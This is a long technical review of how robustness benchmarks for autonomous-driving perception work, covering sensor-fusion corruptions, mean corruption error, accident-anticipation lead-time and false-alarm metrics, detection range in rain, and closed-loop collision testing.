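Many automated cars combine camera and lidar data in one perception model (sensor fusion), which creates further ways to fail. A tester can remove one sensor, degrade one or both, or leave both clean but misalign their data. For spatial misalignment, the tester changes the stored position or angle of one sensor relative to the other. For temporal misalignment, the tester pairs a new camera image with an old lidar scan. At a closing speed of 16.5 metres a second, a scan that is a tenth of a second old shows the car ahead 1.65 metres too far away.

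Bad weather affects cameras and lidar at the same time, so Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) applied fog, snow and motion blur to both sensors simultaneously, at the same severity level, in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*. Nine of the 13 corruptions tested by Hao and colleagues also affect both sensors, including combined faults such as a dead camera with lidar crosstalk.

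### Severity levels and mean corruption error

The designers of a benchmark choose the settings for each severity level, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur may not be equally harmful, and the steps between levels may not be equal. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested BEVFusion, a camera-lidar detector, at three levels of camera fog. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. BEVFusion scored 0.70 on clean data and 0.65, 0.60 and 0.35 as the fog level increased. About 70% of the loss came in the last step, so the average of the three fog scores (0.53) is a poor summary.

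Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with a baseline. For corruption c, they add up the model's error rates E over the severity levels s and divide by the baseline model's total. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all N corruptions:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \text{CE}_c$$

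The baseline scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. In lidar tests, the error is 1 minus the accuracy score. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Corruption | Baseline, levels 1 to 3 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fog | 40%, 50%, 60% | 32%, 40%, 48% | 20%, 25%, 30% |
| Missing beams | 30%, 40%, 50% | 24%, 32%, 40% | 18%, 24%, 30% |
| Crosstalk | 20%, 30%, 50% | 16%, 24%, 40% | 25%, 35%, 70% |

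In fog, model A's errors add up to 120 and the baseline's to 150, so model A's corruption error is 80%. Model A also scores 80% on the other two corruptions, which makes its mean corruption error (mCE) 80%. Model B scores 50%, 60% and 130% on the three corruptions, so its mCE is also 80%. Judged by mCE alone, the two models look equally robust, even though in heavy crosstalk model B is wrong 70% of the time and model A 40%.

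A model that is the most accurate on clean data can do worse than others on corrupted data. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) trained models on clean data to label every lidar point with a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, then tested them on Robo3D's corrupted nuScenes scans. They measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true labels, averaged over classes. HARP-NeXt had the best clean score, 77.1%, against 73.5% for the baseline, Minkowski. But its mean corruption error (mCE) was 105.7%, worse than the baseline's 100%.

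Under crosstalk, HARP-NeXt scored 67.3% and Minkowski 26.6%. Under motion blur, HARP-NeXt scored 34.9% and Minkowski 73.4%. Averaged over all eight corruptions, HARP-NeXt was more accurate, at 59.9% against 56.4%. The mCE, with Minkowski as the baseline, reverses this order because Minkowski's error under motion blur is so low that HARP-NeXt's is 245% of it. With HARP-NeXt as the baseline, Minkowski would have an mCE of about 122%. So whichever model is the baseline looks better, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do.

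Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. But the published averages give every corruption the same weight, so lidar crosstalk counts as much as fog. A manufacturer that knew how often its cars met each condition could reweight the results, as long as they were published separately for each corruption.

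### When the model has trained on the test corruptions

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make lidar detectors more robust and more efficient. They made one fixed corrupted copy of each clean frame, using six types of corruption at level 4 of 5: fewer points, extra points, Gaussian noise, background clutter, rain and snow. They narrowed the detectors' networks and trained them on the clean and corrupted frames together, starting with the frames whose detections the corruption changed least. They then tested the detectors in a single pass over a validation set that mixed all six corruptions.

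The results below are average precision (AP) for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Full-size retrained" means the original detector after ordinary training on the same mixture of clean and corrupted frames.

| Detector | Version | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PointRCNN | Original | 80.65 | 61.03 |
| PointRCNN | Full-size retrained | 80.01 | 64.73 |
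| PointRCNN | Han and colleagues' method | 80.04 | 64.35 |
| SECOND | Original | 81.61 | 62.17 |
| SECOND | Full-size retrained | 78.02 | 67.84 |
| SECOND | Han and colleagues' method | 79.05 | 67.10 |

Corruption lowered the original detectors' accuracy by almost 20 points, and the new method recovered 3 to 5 of them. Ordinary retraining recovered slightly more, so the robustness seems to come mainly from training on corrupted data. The method's advantage is efficiency, since with it PointRCNN ran about 20% faster and used 54% less memory on clean KITTI frames.

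Both the retrained detectors and the new ones were trained on the six test corruptions at the same severity, a practice Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage. A manufacturer should train its product on the degradation it expects, but the test then measures how well the detector handles familiar faults. Testing the corruptions in a single mixed pass also loses part of the method's benefit, because an engineer can't tell whether snow or clutter caused the remaining errors.

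Han and colleagues also split their results by distance on ONCE, another driving dataset. PointRCNN's AP for cars under corruption rose from 49.60 to 64.57 within 30 metres, from 17.85 to 24.40 between 30 and 50 metres, and from 7.62 to 7.64 beyond 50 metres. The average over the three ranges rose by 7 points, but almost none of that improvement came beyond 50 metres, where a fast car has to start braking. A car that brakes from 62 mph at 6 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop.

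A relative robustness score can improve while a detector gets worse, as happened with pedestrians on ONCE. Robo3D's resilience rate is accuracy on corrupted data divided by accuracy on clean data. The original PointRCNN had a pedestrian AP of 4.95 on clean frames and 4.19 on corrupted ones, a resilience rate of 85%. With the new method, AP fell to 3.98 on clean frames and 3.87 on corrupted ones, but the resilience rate rose to 97%. The new detector scored as very robust even though it was nearly useless for finding pedestrians, with or without corruption.

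### Missing and corrupted sensors in fusion systems

Fusion should help when one sensor fails, because the other still works, but whether it does depends heavily on training. Essl and colleagues removed the camera or the lidar completely on nuScenes and measured mean average precision (mAP), the AP averaged over ten object classes, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
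|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |

BEVFusion detects almost nothing without lidar, even when all six cameras are working. Essl and colleagues trained a modified version, SB-BEVFusion, on a mix of inputs from both sensors, lidar alone and cameras alone, and it kept far more of its accuracy after losing either sensor. UniBEV is slightly behind the others when both sensors work, so a test on clean data would rank it last, but it is well ahead when only the cameras work.

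A faulty sensor that still sends data can be harder to handle than a missing one, because the system keeps using its data. Ding and colleagues trained their model only on clean data, so the test corruptions were new to it, and compared it with BEVFusion and others. BEVFusion scored 68.5 mAP (out of 100) on clean data, and the table shows how many points it lost at the heaviest corruption level.

| Corruption | Lidar only corrupted | Camera only corrupted | Both corrupted |
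|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 17.7 |

In all three rows, the loss with both sensors corrupted is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. A working lidar can compensate for a camera degraded by fog, but not when the same fog degrades the lidar. Benchmarks that corrupt one sensor at a time will therefore tend to understate how much weather degrades a fusion system. Ding and colleagues' model lost 5.6, 11.1 and 16.7 points with both sensors corrupted, which is less than BEVFusion lost, though only by about a point for snow and motion blur.

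Hao and colleagues found a similar effect in a different task, drawing maps of lane boundaries and road markings from camera and lidar data. One model, MapTR, kept 79% of its clean accuracy with a dead camera and 85% with lidar crosstalk. With both faults it kept 58%, less than the 67% or so expected if they acted independently.

The improved version was trained with one sensor's data randomly removed, among other changes. Its mean score over the 13 corruptions rose from 70% to 79% of clean accuracy. It gained a lot where the test resembled the training, such as with a dead camera, where the score rose from 79% to 93%. But the score fell from 69% to 63% when the camera and lidar were misaligned, and rose only from 20% to 24% in snow. A model can therefore average 79% across the corruptions while losing about three quarters of its accuracy in snow.

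*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest set of individual results, covering all 20 corruptions and five levels of the 2023 benchmark's KITTI-C. It adds small modules to an existing detector, Focals Conv-F, to correct its internal camera and lidar signals, and leaves the detector itself unchanged. These modules, too, were trained on simulated corruptions. Average car AP under corruption rose from 73.65 to 77.01, and clean AP stayed at about 86.

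Those averages combine very different results. Without the modules, the detector kept an AP of almost 86 under lidar crosstalk and one type of lidar noise, but fell to 35 in snow, 42 in rain and 45 in fog. The modules raised the three weather results to between 55 and 62. Under a corruption that affects moving objects, AP was 28 without the modules and 29 with them. Detecting moving objects is a large part of a collision-warning system's job, but this corruption makes up one twentieth of the average.

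### What AP leaves out, and what the tests are for

AP counts every labelled car of a given difficulty equally, so a parked car across the street counts as much as a car stopped 30 metres ahead in the same lane, although only the second can cause an alarm. Averages over classes can also hide a low score on one class. In Abou Haidar and colleagues' tests on clean scans from SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with labelled points, the model FRNet had the highest overall score. When they merged pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists into one class, FRNet scored 56% on it, while another model, Minkowski, scored 84%.

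Like AUROC, AP doesn't depend on a single cut-off, but a detector in a car uses one. Thai and colleagues show a few example scenes with the cut-off at 0.5 and corruption at level 2 of 5. The original detector found 1 of 15 cars in snow, 5 of 19 in rain and 4 of 10 in fog. With the added modules, it found 8, 16 and 10. Thai and colleagues make clear that they hand-picked these scenes as illustrations, so the counts don't estimate recall. But no one could have inferred from an AP of 35 in snow that the detector would miss 14 of 15 cars in such a scene.

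Supporters of these benchmarks can accept that an average score has no direct meaning on the road. A shared, repeatable test is still very useful for comparing models. Hendrycks and Dietterich presented their benchmark as a common standard that would stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking favourable results, and Han and colleagues state that AP measures detection quality rather than driving safety. Detection quality still matters for collision warnings, because a system whose detector can't find cars in fog won't warn about them at any threshold.

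The tests also help researchers find the causes of lost accuracy. BEVFusion's collapse without lidar suggests that it depends on having both sensors, and training on single sensors reduced that dependence. Kong and colleagues tested 34 models, and those that flatten the lidar scan into an image generally lost more accuracy than those that divide space into small cubes. They designed a training method that makes a model less sensitive to the density of the lidar points.

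Such a diagnosis may not transfer to another sensor, though. Abou Haidar and colleagues trained Minkowski separately on nuScenes (32-beam lidar) and SemanticKITTI (64-beam lidar). Crosstalk did the most harm of the eight corruptions on nuScenes but the least on SemanticKITTI. Motion blur had almost no effect on nuScenes but was the worst corruption on SemanticKITTI, where it cut the model's score from 64% to 33%. An engineer who chose Minkowski for its resistance to motion blur on one lidar could be badly wrong about the other, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the test with data from its own sensor.

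## The case for testing the decision at the deployed threshold

Average precision (AP) is useful for comparing lidar detectors, but a driver experiences only the alarm. It has to sound for real dangers, early enough to act on, and without so many false alarms that the driver starts ignoring it. To test whether the alarm is robust, researchers can fix the decision threshold at the value the vehicle will use, degrade the sensor data, and measure missed dangers, warning time and false alarms.

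They mainly argue that a ranking score can't replace these counts, because AUROC and AP don't change when degradation lowers every score by the same amount. Dashcam accident prediction is a good test of this argument because its models output a risk score for every frame and its researchers already measure how early the alarm comes.

### How researchers score accident prediction

A typical test clip lasts about five seconds and shows either an accident or safe driving. The model gives each frame a score from 0 to 1, and the alarm starts at the first frame whose score exceeds the threshold. The warning lead time, or time to accident (TTA), runs from that frame to the collision.

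Suppose a clip runs at 20 frames a second and the collision comes at frame 90. The collision-risk score first passes 0.5 at frame 60 and 0.7 at frame 78, and it peaks at 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 gives the driver 1.5 seconds of warning, a threshold of 0.7 gives 0.6 seconds, and a threshold of 0.9 gives none.

Most papers then average over all thresholds. They report AP together with the mean lead time,

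$$\text{mTTA} = \int_0^1 \text{TTA}_a \, da$$

where $\text{TTA}_a$ is the lead time at threshold a. Some add the lead time at the threshold that gives 80% recall. That is a single threshold, but researchers find it separately for each model from the labels of the test clips, which a car on the road doesn't have.

A fair measure of lead time also requires knowing when the danger became visible. For the Nexar dashcam clips, ten annotators marked when a driver should have intervened. Moura and colleagues used the second-latest of these times, by which nine of the ten thought the driver should act. The dangerous clips in the test set end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, with the 1.0 and 1.5 second cuts included only if the danger was already visible. A model gives each clip one score, and its result is the mean of its AP at the three times.

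Scoring at set times gives a model no credit for an alarm it raised long before the danger appeared. But the result is still an average over thresholds, so an engineer can't use it to determine how many of the Nexar events would trigger a warning in a car.

### Why a long mean lead time can mislead

A model that raises an alarm in the first frame of every clip gets the longest possible lead time. In DAD, a collection of Taiwanese dashcam clips, that maximum is about 4.5 seconds, because the accident always comes at frame 90 of 100 and the clips run at 20 frames a second. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean lead time of 4.47 seconds on DAD, with an AP of 87.7%.

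A mean so close to the maximum suggests that, at most thresholds, the alarm came on almost as soon as an accident clip began. The high AP shows that the model separated accident clips from safe ones, but it may have done so by recognising a type of scene before any danger was visible.

Guan and colleagues warn that a model can achieve a long lead time by predicting accidents indiscriminately, so they report AP alongside it. This safeguard fails when nearly every clip contains an accident. *ROAR* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the A3D dataset in which 1,087 of 1,201 clips contain one. On that version, a model that gave every frame the maximum score would have an AP of about 90% and the longest possible lead time.

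The usual calculation of lead time can also count false alarms as warnings, as *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out. If a model raises an alarm over a harmless van and an unrelated crash happens three seconds later, that calculation gives it a lead time of three seconds. Zhao, Zou and colleagues instead count lead time only from the moment annotators saw the danger appear, treat earlier alarms as false, and give a missed accident a lead time of zero. The mean lead time can then be at most 1.86 seconds on the CAP dataset and 1.66 seconds on DADA. The researchers attribute published lead times of more than three seconds to the usual calculation.

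Their correction depends on when annotators think the danger appeared. Zhao and colleagues examined four example clips closely and judged two of the labels too early and one too late. Combining ten annotators' judgements, as Moura and colleagues did, reduces this problem but takes much more annotation work.

### Recall under a limit on false alarms

Zhao and colleagues also limit the false-alarm rate. Their model predicts an accident score for each tenth of a second over the next two seconds and raises an alarm if any score exceeds the threshold. They averaged its recall over false-alarm rates up to the limit. The table gives their results on the CAP dataset.

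| Limit on false-alarm rate | Recall 0.5 to 1.0 s before | Recall 1.0 to 1.5 s before | Recall 1.5 to 2.0 s before | Mean lead time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94% | 84% | 72% | 1.59 s |
| 10% | 67% | 40% | 21% | 0.86 s |
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% | 0.44 s |

With no limit on false alarms, the model appears to predict most accidents more than 1.5 seconds ahead. When the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, its mean recall 1.5 seconds before the crash is 2%. This is an average over all false-alarm rates up to 1%, so recall at exactly 1% would be somewhat higher, but few drivers would get a warning close to the 2.1 seconds that the IIHS test requires.

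Even the 1% limit on false alarms is lenient. The safe examples for the recall figures were half-second segments, and an hour of driving contains 7,200 of them. At a 1% rate, 72 segments an hour would be wrongly flagged, which is 1.2 false alarms a minute unless several consecutive segments counted as one alarm. Zhao and colleagues consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable.

Lead time can be misleading even after correction. Under the 10% limit, an older method that is also called CAP had a mean recall of 3.6% over the three time windows, below the 5% or so that random scores would give. Yet its mean lead time was 0.64 seconds, longer than the 0.54 seconds of a simple baseline with a mean recall of 28%. Engineers therefore need to see recall, false alarms and lead time together, at the same threshold.

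Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, did this for six alerting models, using one threshold per model and one decision a second. They combined the results in a utility score,

$$\text{DAUS} = (M\,R\,P\,U)^{1/4}$$

where M is a ranking score averaged over thresholds, R is the share of dangerous videos with an alarm, P is the precision of the individual decisions, and U is the lead time relative to a target. Because the terms multiply, a model that does very badly on one of them can't make up for it easily with the others.

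MViT-V2-S had the best ranking score of the six models (0.530) but the lowest utility (0.433) and the lowest precision (13%). It also had the longest lead time in the last four seconds before the event, 3.1 seconds, which fits the suspicion that frequent alarms can produce long lead times. Wang and colleagues' own model had the highest utility (0.488), but its precision was 19%, so about four in five of its alert decisions were wrong. None of these comparisons used deliberately degraded video.

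### ROAR's test with added noise

Liu and colleagues designed ROAR specifically to predict accidents from poor sensor data. It extracts numerical features from each video frame and uses a wavelet transform to split them into a smooth part and a detailed part, which should make the model less sensitive to noise. They tested it on three datasets:

| Dataset | Accident clips | Safe clips | AP | Mean lead time |
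|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAD | 620 | 1,130 | 76.0% | 3.92 s |
| CCD | 1,500 | 3,000 | 99.8% | 3.24 s |
| A3D | 1,087 | 114 | 95.3% | 3.73 s |

Those results are for clean data. Liu and colleagues then added Gaussian noise as a stand-in for fog, heavy rain and poor light, but reported the noisy-data results only for A3D.

| Noise variance | AP | Mean lead time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95.3% | 3.73 s |
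| 0.1 | 94.6% | 3.27 s |
| 0.2 | 94.6% | 3.16 s |
| 0.5 | 94.9% | 3.32 s |
| 1.5 | 93.9% | 3.99 s |
| 5 | 93.5% | 3.33 s |
| 20 | 92.3% | 3.32 s |

The three-point fall in AP that Liu and colleagues take as evidence of robustness is large compared with ROAR's advantage over random scoring. Random scores would give an AP of about 90.5% on A3D. If the test clips have the same mix as the whole dataset, ROAR is only 4.8 points better than chance on clean data and 1.8 points better at the highest noise level, so the noise removed more than 60% of its advantage.

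The severity of the noise is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they added it to the pixels or to the extracted features. They show distorted video frames, which suggests pixels, but they also say that some of the original video is no longer available, and Guan and colleagues used ready-made features for A3D. A variance of 20 means a standard deviation of about 4.5, which would be barely visible on pixels that range from 0 to 255 but would wipe out the picture if pixels were scaled from 0 to 1.

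Liu and colleagues write that the added noise also trains the model to handle imperfect data, so they probably used noisy clips in training. If so, the test measures how well ROAR performs under noise like that in its training data. They don't say whether they tested one model at all the noise levels or trained a separate model for each.

Liu and colleagues claim that ROAR still beats nearly all other models when noise is added, but the other models' scores come from clean data. At the highest noise level, ROAR's AP equals the lowest of those clean scores. On data without added noise, removing the wavelet transform lowered AP from 95.3% to 92.6%. They don't report testing that version with noise, so their results don't show that the wavelet transform protects the model against it.

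The lead times don't follow a clear pattern. At a noise variance of 1.5, the mean is longer than on clean data. The noise may have raised scores in general, so that alarms started earlier in accident clips and also sounded in safe ones. A false-alarm rate would help settle this, but the results don't include one. With the same mix of clips, only about 23 of the 240 test clips would be safe, so each false alarm would change the rate by more than four percentage points.

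Liu and colleagues apply a fixed threshold only in four example clips from DAD, using a threshold of 0.5 and noise with a variance of 0.2. ROAR correctly gave no warning in one safe clip and warned 1.2 seconds before one accident. It raised a false alarm over fast motorcycles and missed a small collision in the distance. The paper shows no clean versions of these clips, so readers cannot tell whether noise caused either error. The ROAR experiments therefore do not show how noise affects misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold.

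### When missing images look like a crash

Guan and colleagues' model combines dashcam video with text from accident reports. To imitate sensor faults, they changed a single accident clip in four ways: they halved the resolution, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25, deleted ten frames (half a second) at regular intervals, and covered the right half of the picture.

Halving the resolution changed the score little, and adding noise also left it fairly stable. Dropping frames and covering half the image both pushed the model towards predicting an accident, and the score rose and fell in time with the missing frames. Guan and colleagues' explanation is that the model treats lost images as a sign of a crash because dashcam images sometimes disappear in real ones.

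Because the model still predicted the accident, Guan and colleagues conclude that it copes with these faults. But any fault that raises the score will look harmless in a clip that contains an accident. The same fault could cause a false alarm in a safe clip, and they didn't report testing one. An experiment on one clip can reveal a possible failure but can't measure how often it happens.

The model made the opposite error in another clip, which showed a distant collision in the dark. The poor conditions raised its score somewhat, but never to the threshold it had learned during training, so it raised no alarm. DSTA, an older video-only model, gave much lower scores and also raised no alarm. Guan and colleagues see their model's higher scores as a sign of robustness, but at the thresholds in use, neither model would have warned the driver.

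A driver would soon notice if a system raised alarms whenever mud covered half the lens, and could clean the lens or switch the system off, but a missed hazard gives the driver no such clue. A robustness test therefore needs accident clips to measure misses and safe clips to measure false alarms, for each type of degradation. With accident clips alone, every alarm would count as correct, so covering the lens could appear to improve recall.

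### The distance at which detection is reliable

For systems that calculate a time to collision, it matters how far away they can reliably detect an object. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car on a motorway whose detection confidence fluctuates beyond about 70 metres and briefly falls to 0.24. With a cut-off of 0.4, the car repeatedly disappears from the system's list of objects and reappears.

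For each image, Jiang and colleagues multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one (the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover). The result, y, runs from 0 to 1. They fit a smooth curve μ(x) to its average at each distance x, and they estimate its spread σ(x) separately for stretches of road where the scatter differs. If y follows a bell curve at each distance, the perception characteristics distance (PCD) is

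$$\text{PCD} = \max\left\{x : \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-y^*}{\sigma(x)}\right) > p^*\right\}$$

The PCD is the farthest distance at which a detector is reliable under a decision rule with two thresholds, y\* and p\*. A detection is good enough if y exceeds y\*, and the detector is reliable at a given distance if the probability of a good enough detection exceeds p\*.

Suppose the average of y is 0.9 − 0.005x in clear weather, where x is in metres, and the spread is 0.1. In rain, the average is 0.8 − 0.006x and the spread is 0.15. These invented figures give the following distances.

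| Required y | Required probability | PCD, clear | PCD, rain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 50% | 120 m | 83 m |
| 0.3 | 90% | 94 m | 51 m |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80 m | 50 m |
| 0.5 | 90% | 54 m | 18 m |
| 0.7 | 50% | 40 m | 17 m |
| 0.7 | 90% | 14 m | none |

Both stricter requirements shorten the reliable distance, and raising the required probability shortens it more in rain because the detections scatter more. A car closing at 37 mph on a stationary one must detect it by about 35 metres to warn 2.1 seconds before impact. If the system needs a y of 0.5 with 90% probability, it detects the stationary car almost 20 metres before that point in clear weather. In rain, it first detects the car reliably at 18 metres, 1.1 seconds before impact.

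Jiang and colleagues measured real detectors on the Virginia Smart Road, a test track where towers produce artificial rain. Cameras on a moving car recorded 1,231 images of a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres. Jiang and colleagues give the rainfall as 64 millimetres an hour in the main text but as 20 and 40 in the supplement, so its exact strength is uncertain. They averaged the PCD over a range of both thresholds. These are the averages for detecting the sedan, in metres:

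| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

Of the five detectors, Deformable DETR had the longest range on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, and the reverse was true of GLIP. Rain in daylight reduced the range by 7% to 45%. The effect of darkness alone is unknown because there were no recordings of a clear night. Streetlights increased the range for the sedan with four of the five detectors but reduced it for the pedestrian with all five.

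The detector with the highest AP did not always have the highest average PCD. On a rainy night, DyHead had a higher AP for the sedan than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133), but a lower average PCD (22 metres against 37). GLIP's results were higher and steadier as the distance changed. The same detector came first on both kinds of measure in 11 of the 16 experiments, so AP was often an adequate guide to which detector had the longest range.

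The experiments have important limits. Jiang and colleagues used general-purpose detectors without training them on the track's images, so the distances don't describe any car on sale. They also kept only the most confident box with the right label from each image, and nearly every image contained the object. The PCD therefore measures missed or poor detections but not false ones, so lowering either threshold always seems to help. Averaging over both thresholds also has the same weakness as AP, because an engineer needs the PCD at the thresholds the car will use.

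### From false frames to false alarms

At ten frames a second, a system makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly trigger it in 36 frames of every hour of safe driving. The driver would hear 36 false alarms an hour if those frames were all far apart, but three alarms of 1.2 seconds each if they came in runs of 12.

Tests on clips have the same problem, because a false-alarm rate per frame can't be compared with a rate per clip unless the researchers also report how the errors cluster. If safe clips are 100 frames long and the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per frame, about 10% of clips will contain at least one false alarm when the errors are independent, but only 0.1% will when the errors always fill whole clips.

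Recall also depends on whether errors persist from frame to frame. Suppose an accident clip has 20 dangerous frames, and degradation lowers the chance of an alarm in each frame to 10%. If the errors are independent, at least one frame triggers an alarm in 88% of such clips. If the error persists for the whole clip, only 10% of clips trigger an alarm. A test that counts any single alarm as a success can therefore make a badly degraded system look good, especially if the simulated noise changes with every frame.

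Merging nearby alarms into events, as Xiong and colleagues did with their planner monitors, brings the count closer to what a driver hears, but the result then depends on the merging rule. If a loose cable interrupts the video every five seconds and each gap triggers a short alarm, there are 720 alarms an hour. A rule that joins alarms less than ten seconds apart would count them all as one event, the same as a single alarm that mud keeps on for the whole hour. Testers should therefore report the total duration of false alarms as well as the number of events.

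### Is one threshold too arbitrary?

Supporters of standard corruption benchmarks can object that a research model has no deployed threshold. Manufacturers will choose different thresholds, and a result at 0.5 may not hold at 0.6. AP and AUROC don't depend on a threshold, which makes models easier to compare.

Testers can answer most of this objection by reporting results at a range of thresholds around the likely one. The table does this for the earlier bell-curve model, with fog lowering both mean scores by 1.

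| Threshold | Recall, clear | Recall, fog | False-alarm rate, clear | False-alarm rate, fog |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 31% | 7% | 0.6% |

Recall falls by 24 to 38 percentage points at every threshold in the range, so fog causes many more misses whichever one is used. The range should include only thresholds a manufacturer might use, and testers should publish the results for each threshold separately.

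Testers also need to fix the thresholds before they degrade the data. Recall at a limited false-alarm rate works well for comparing models on clean clips, but recalculating it on foggy clips in effect sets a new threshold for fog. In the example, a threshold of 0 restores recall to 84% with a false-alarm rate of 16%, so the fog seems to do no harm. But the car still uses a threshold of 1, so it catches 50% of the dangers.

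Models that score risk on different scales can be compared in the same way. The tester sets each model's threshold to give the same number of false alarms per hour on clean data, then keeps it there for every type and level of degradation. One model may then miss more dangers while another raises more false alarms. Which is safer depends on how serious each kind of error is and, in a car that brakes by itself, on what happens after the decision.

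## The case for counting collisions in closed-loop simulation

When an automatic braking system briefly fails to detect a stopped car, the vehicle may stop slightly closer to it, bump it gently or hit it at full speed. The count of missed detections is the same in all three cases. Supporters of closed-loop testing argue that a perception error matters only for its effect on the vehicle's behavior. They want testers to degrade the sensor data while the system is driving and count collisions.

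### How one late detection changes the rest of the drive

A closed-loop simulator repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The simulator renders what the car's sensors would record from its current position.
2. The tester's software degrades those data, for example by adding fog.
3. The driving system detects objects, estimates the risk and decides whether to brake or steer.
4. A model of the vehicle calculates the car's new speed and position, and the simulator moves the other road users.
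5. The simulator checks for a collision, then renders the next frame from the new position.

A test on recorded data has no fourth step, so the next frame is the same whether or not the system braked.

Suppose a car is driving at 37 mph towards a stationary car, and its system brakes at a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, when the gap is 24.8 metres. At a deceleration a of 6 metres per second squared, it needs 22.7 metres to stop. If it starts braking at a distance d shorter than this, it hits the stationary car at a speed of $\sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$, where v is its original speed.

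| Delay in detection | Distance when braking starts | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| None | 24.8 m | Stops 2.1 m short |
| 0.1 s | 23.1 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.3 s | 19.8 m | Hits at 13 mph |
| 0.5 s | 16.5 m | Hits at 19 mph |
| 1.0 s | 8.3 m | Hits at 29 mph |

In this scenario, at ten frames a second, missing the car in one frame has no consequence, but missing it in three causes a crash. Measured by accuracy, the second failure would be only three times as bad as the first.

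In a closed loop, braking can also make up for detection errors. If the system detects the stationary car on time, brakes for half a second and then loses it, the moving car has slowed to 30 mph and has 1.3 seconds left before impact, instead of 1.0 second without the braking. This gives the detector about three extra frames to find the stationary car again, which a recorded test would never include. Errors can also build up through the car's own movement. For example, a car that swerves around a false obstacle may end up where a parked van hides a real one.

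### Braking when a monitor predicts a collision

Xiong and colleagues tested their collision monitors in a closed loop with one of their four planners, UniAD, which plans a path from camera images. They used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera views of scenes from the nuScenes recordings and adds a road user on a collision course. At each step a monitor scored UniAD's planned path. When the score reached the threshold, the car braked to a standstill at up to 6 metres per second squared and held the brake until the run ended.

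The simpler monitor uses only the planner's internal signals. The geometry monitor also uses the planner's predicted positions of other road users relative to its path. The table compares the share of runs that ended in a collision for both monitors, UniAD alone, and the hand-written rule that checks whether a predicted object overlaps the path.

| Scenario | UniAD alone | With rule | With simpler monitor | With geometry monitor |
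|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stationary object | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Braking when the geometry monitor raised an alarm almost eliminated collisions with stationary objects. It helped much less when another vehicle was approaching head-on, because a stopped car is still in the other vehicle's path.

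The geometry monitor's alarms look far more reliable in the simulator than on recorded drives. With the threshold set to catch half the colliding plans, 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms on nuScenes were correct, depending on the planner, compared with 95.0% in NeuroNCAP. The difference is almost entirely due to danger being much more common in the simulator. For UniAD, the published figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless moments in both tests.

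The braking test required a threshold, so Xiong and colleagues divided the scenes into five groups and chose each group's threshold by maximising recall minus the false-alarm rate on other scenes. The five thresholds for the geometry monitor ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although the planner and the monitor's design were the same throughout. A production car would have a single threshold, and this spread suggests its value would depend heavily on which scenes the engineers used to set it.

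These thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 6% to 20% per decision on the scenes used to set them. Because the brake stays on, a single false alarm is enough to stop the car. The recorded simulated runs averaged about 11 decisions. If errors were independent, a harmless run of that length would have a 50% to 91% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors come in clusters, so the true chance is probably lower.

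Recorded driving gives a better idea of the false alarms. In the recorded data, Xiong and colleagues counted a run of alarms as false if no dangerous moment occurred during it or in the next three seconds. When they allowed one false alarm a minute, the geometry monitor detected 46% to 69% of the collision episodes. That rate is too high for a system that stops the car at each alarm, because drivers would switch it off.

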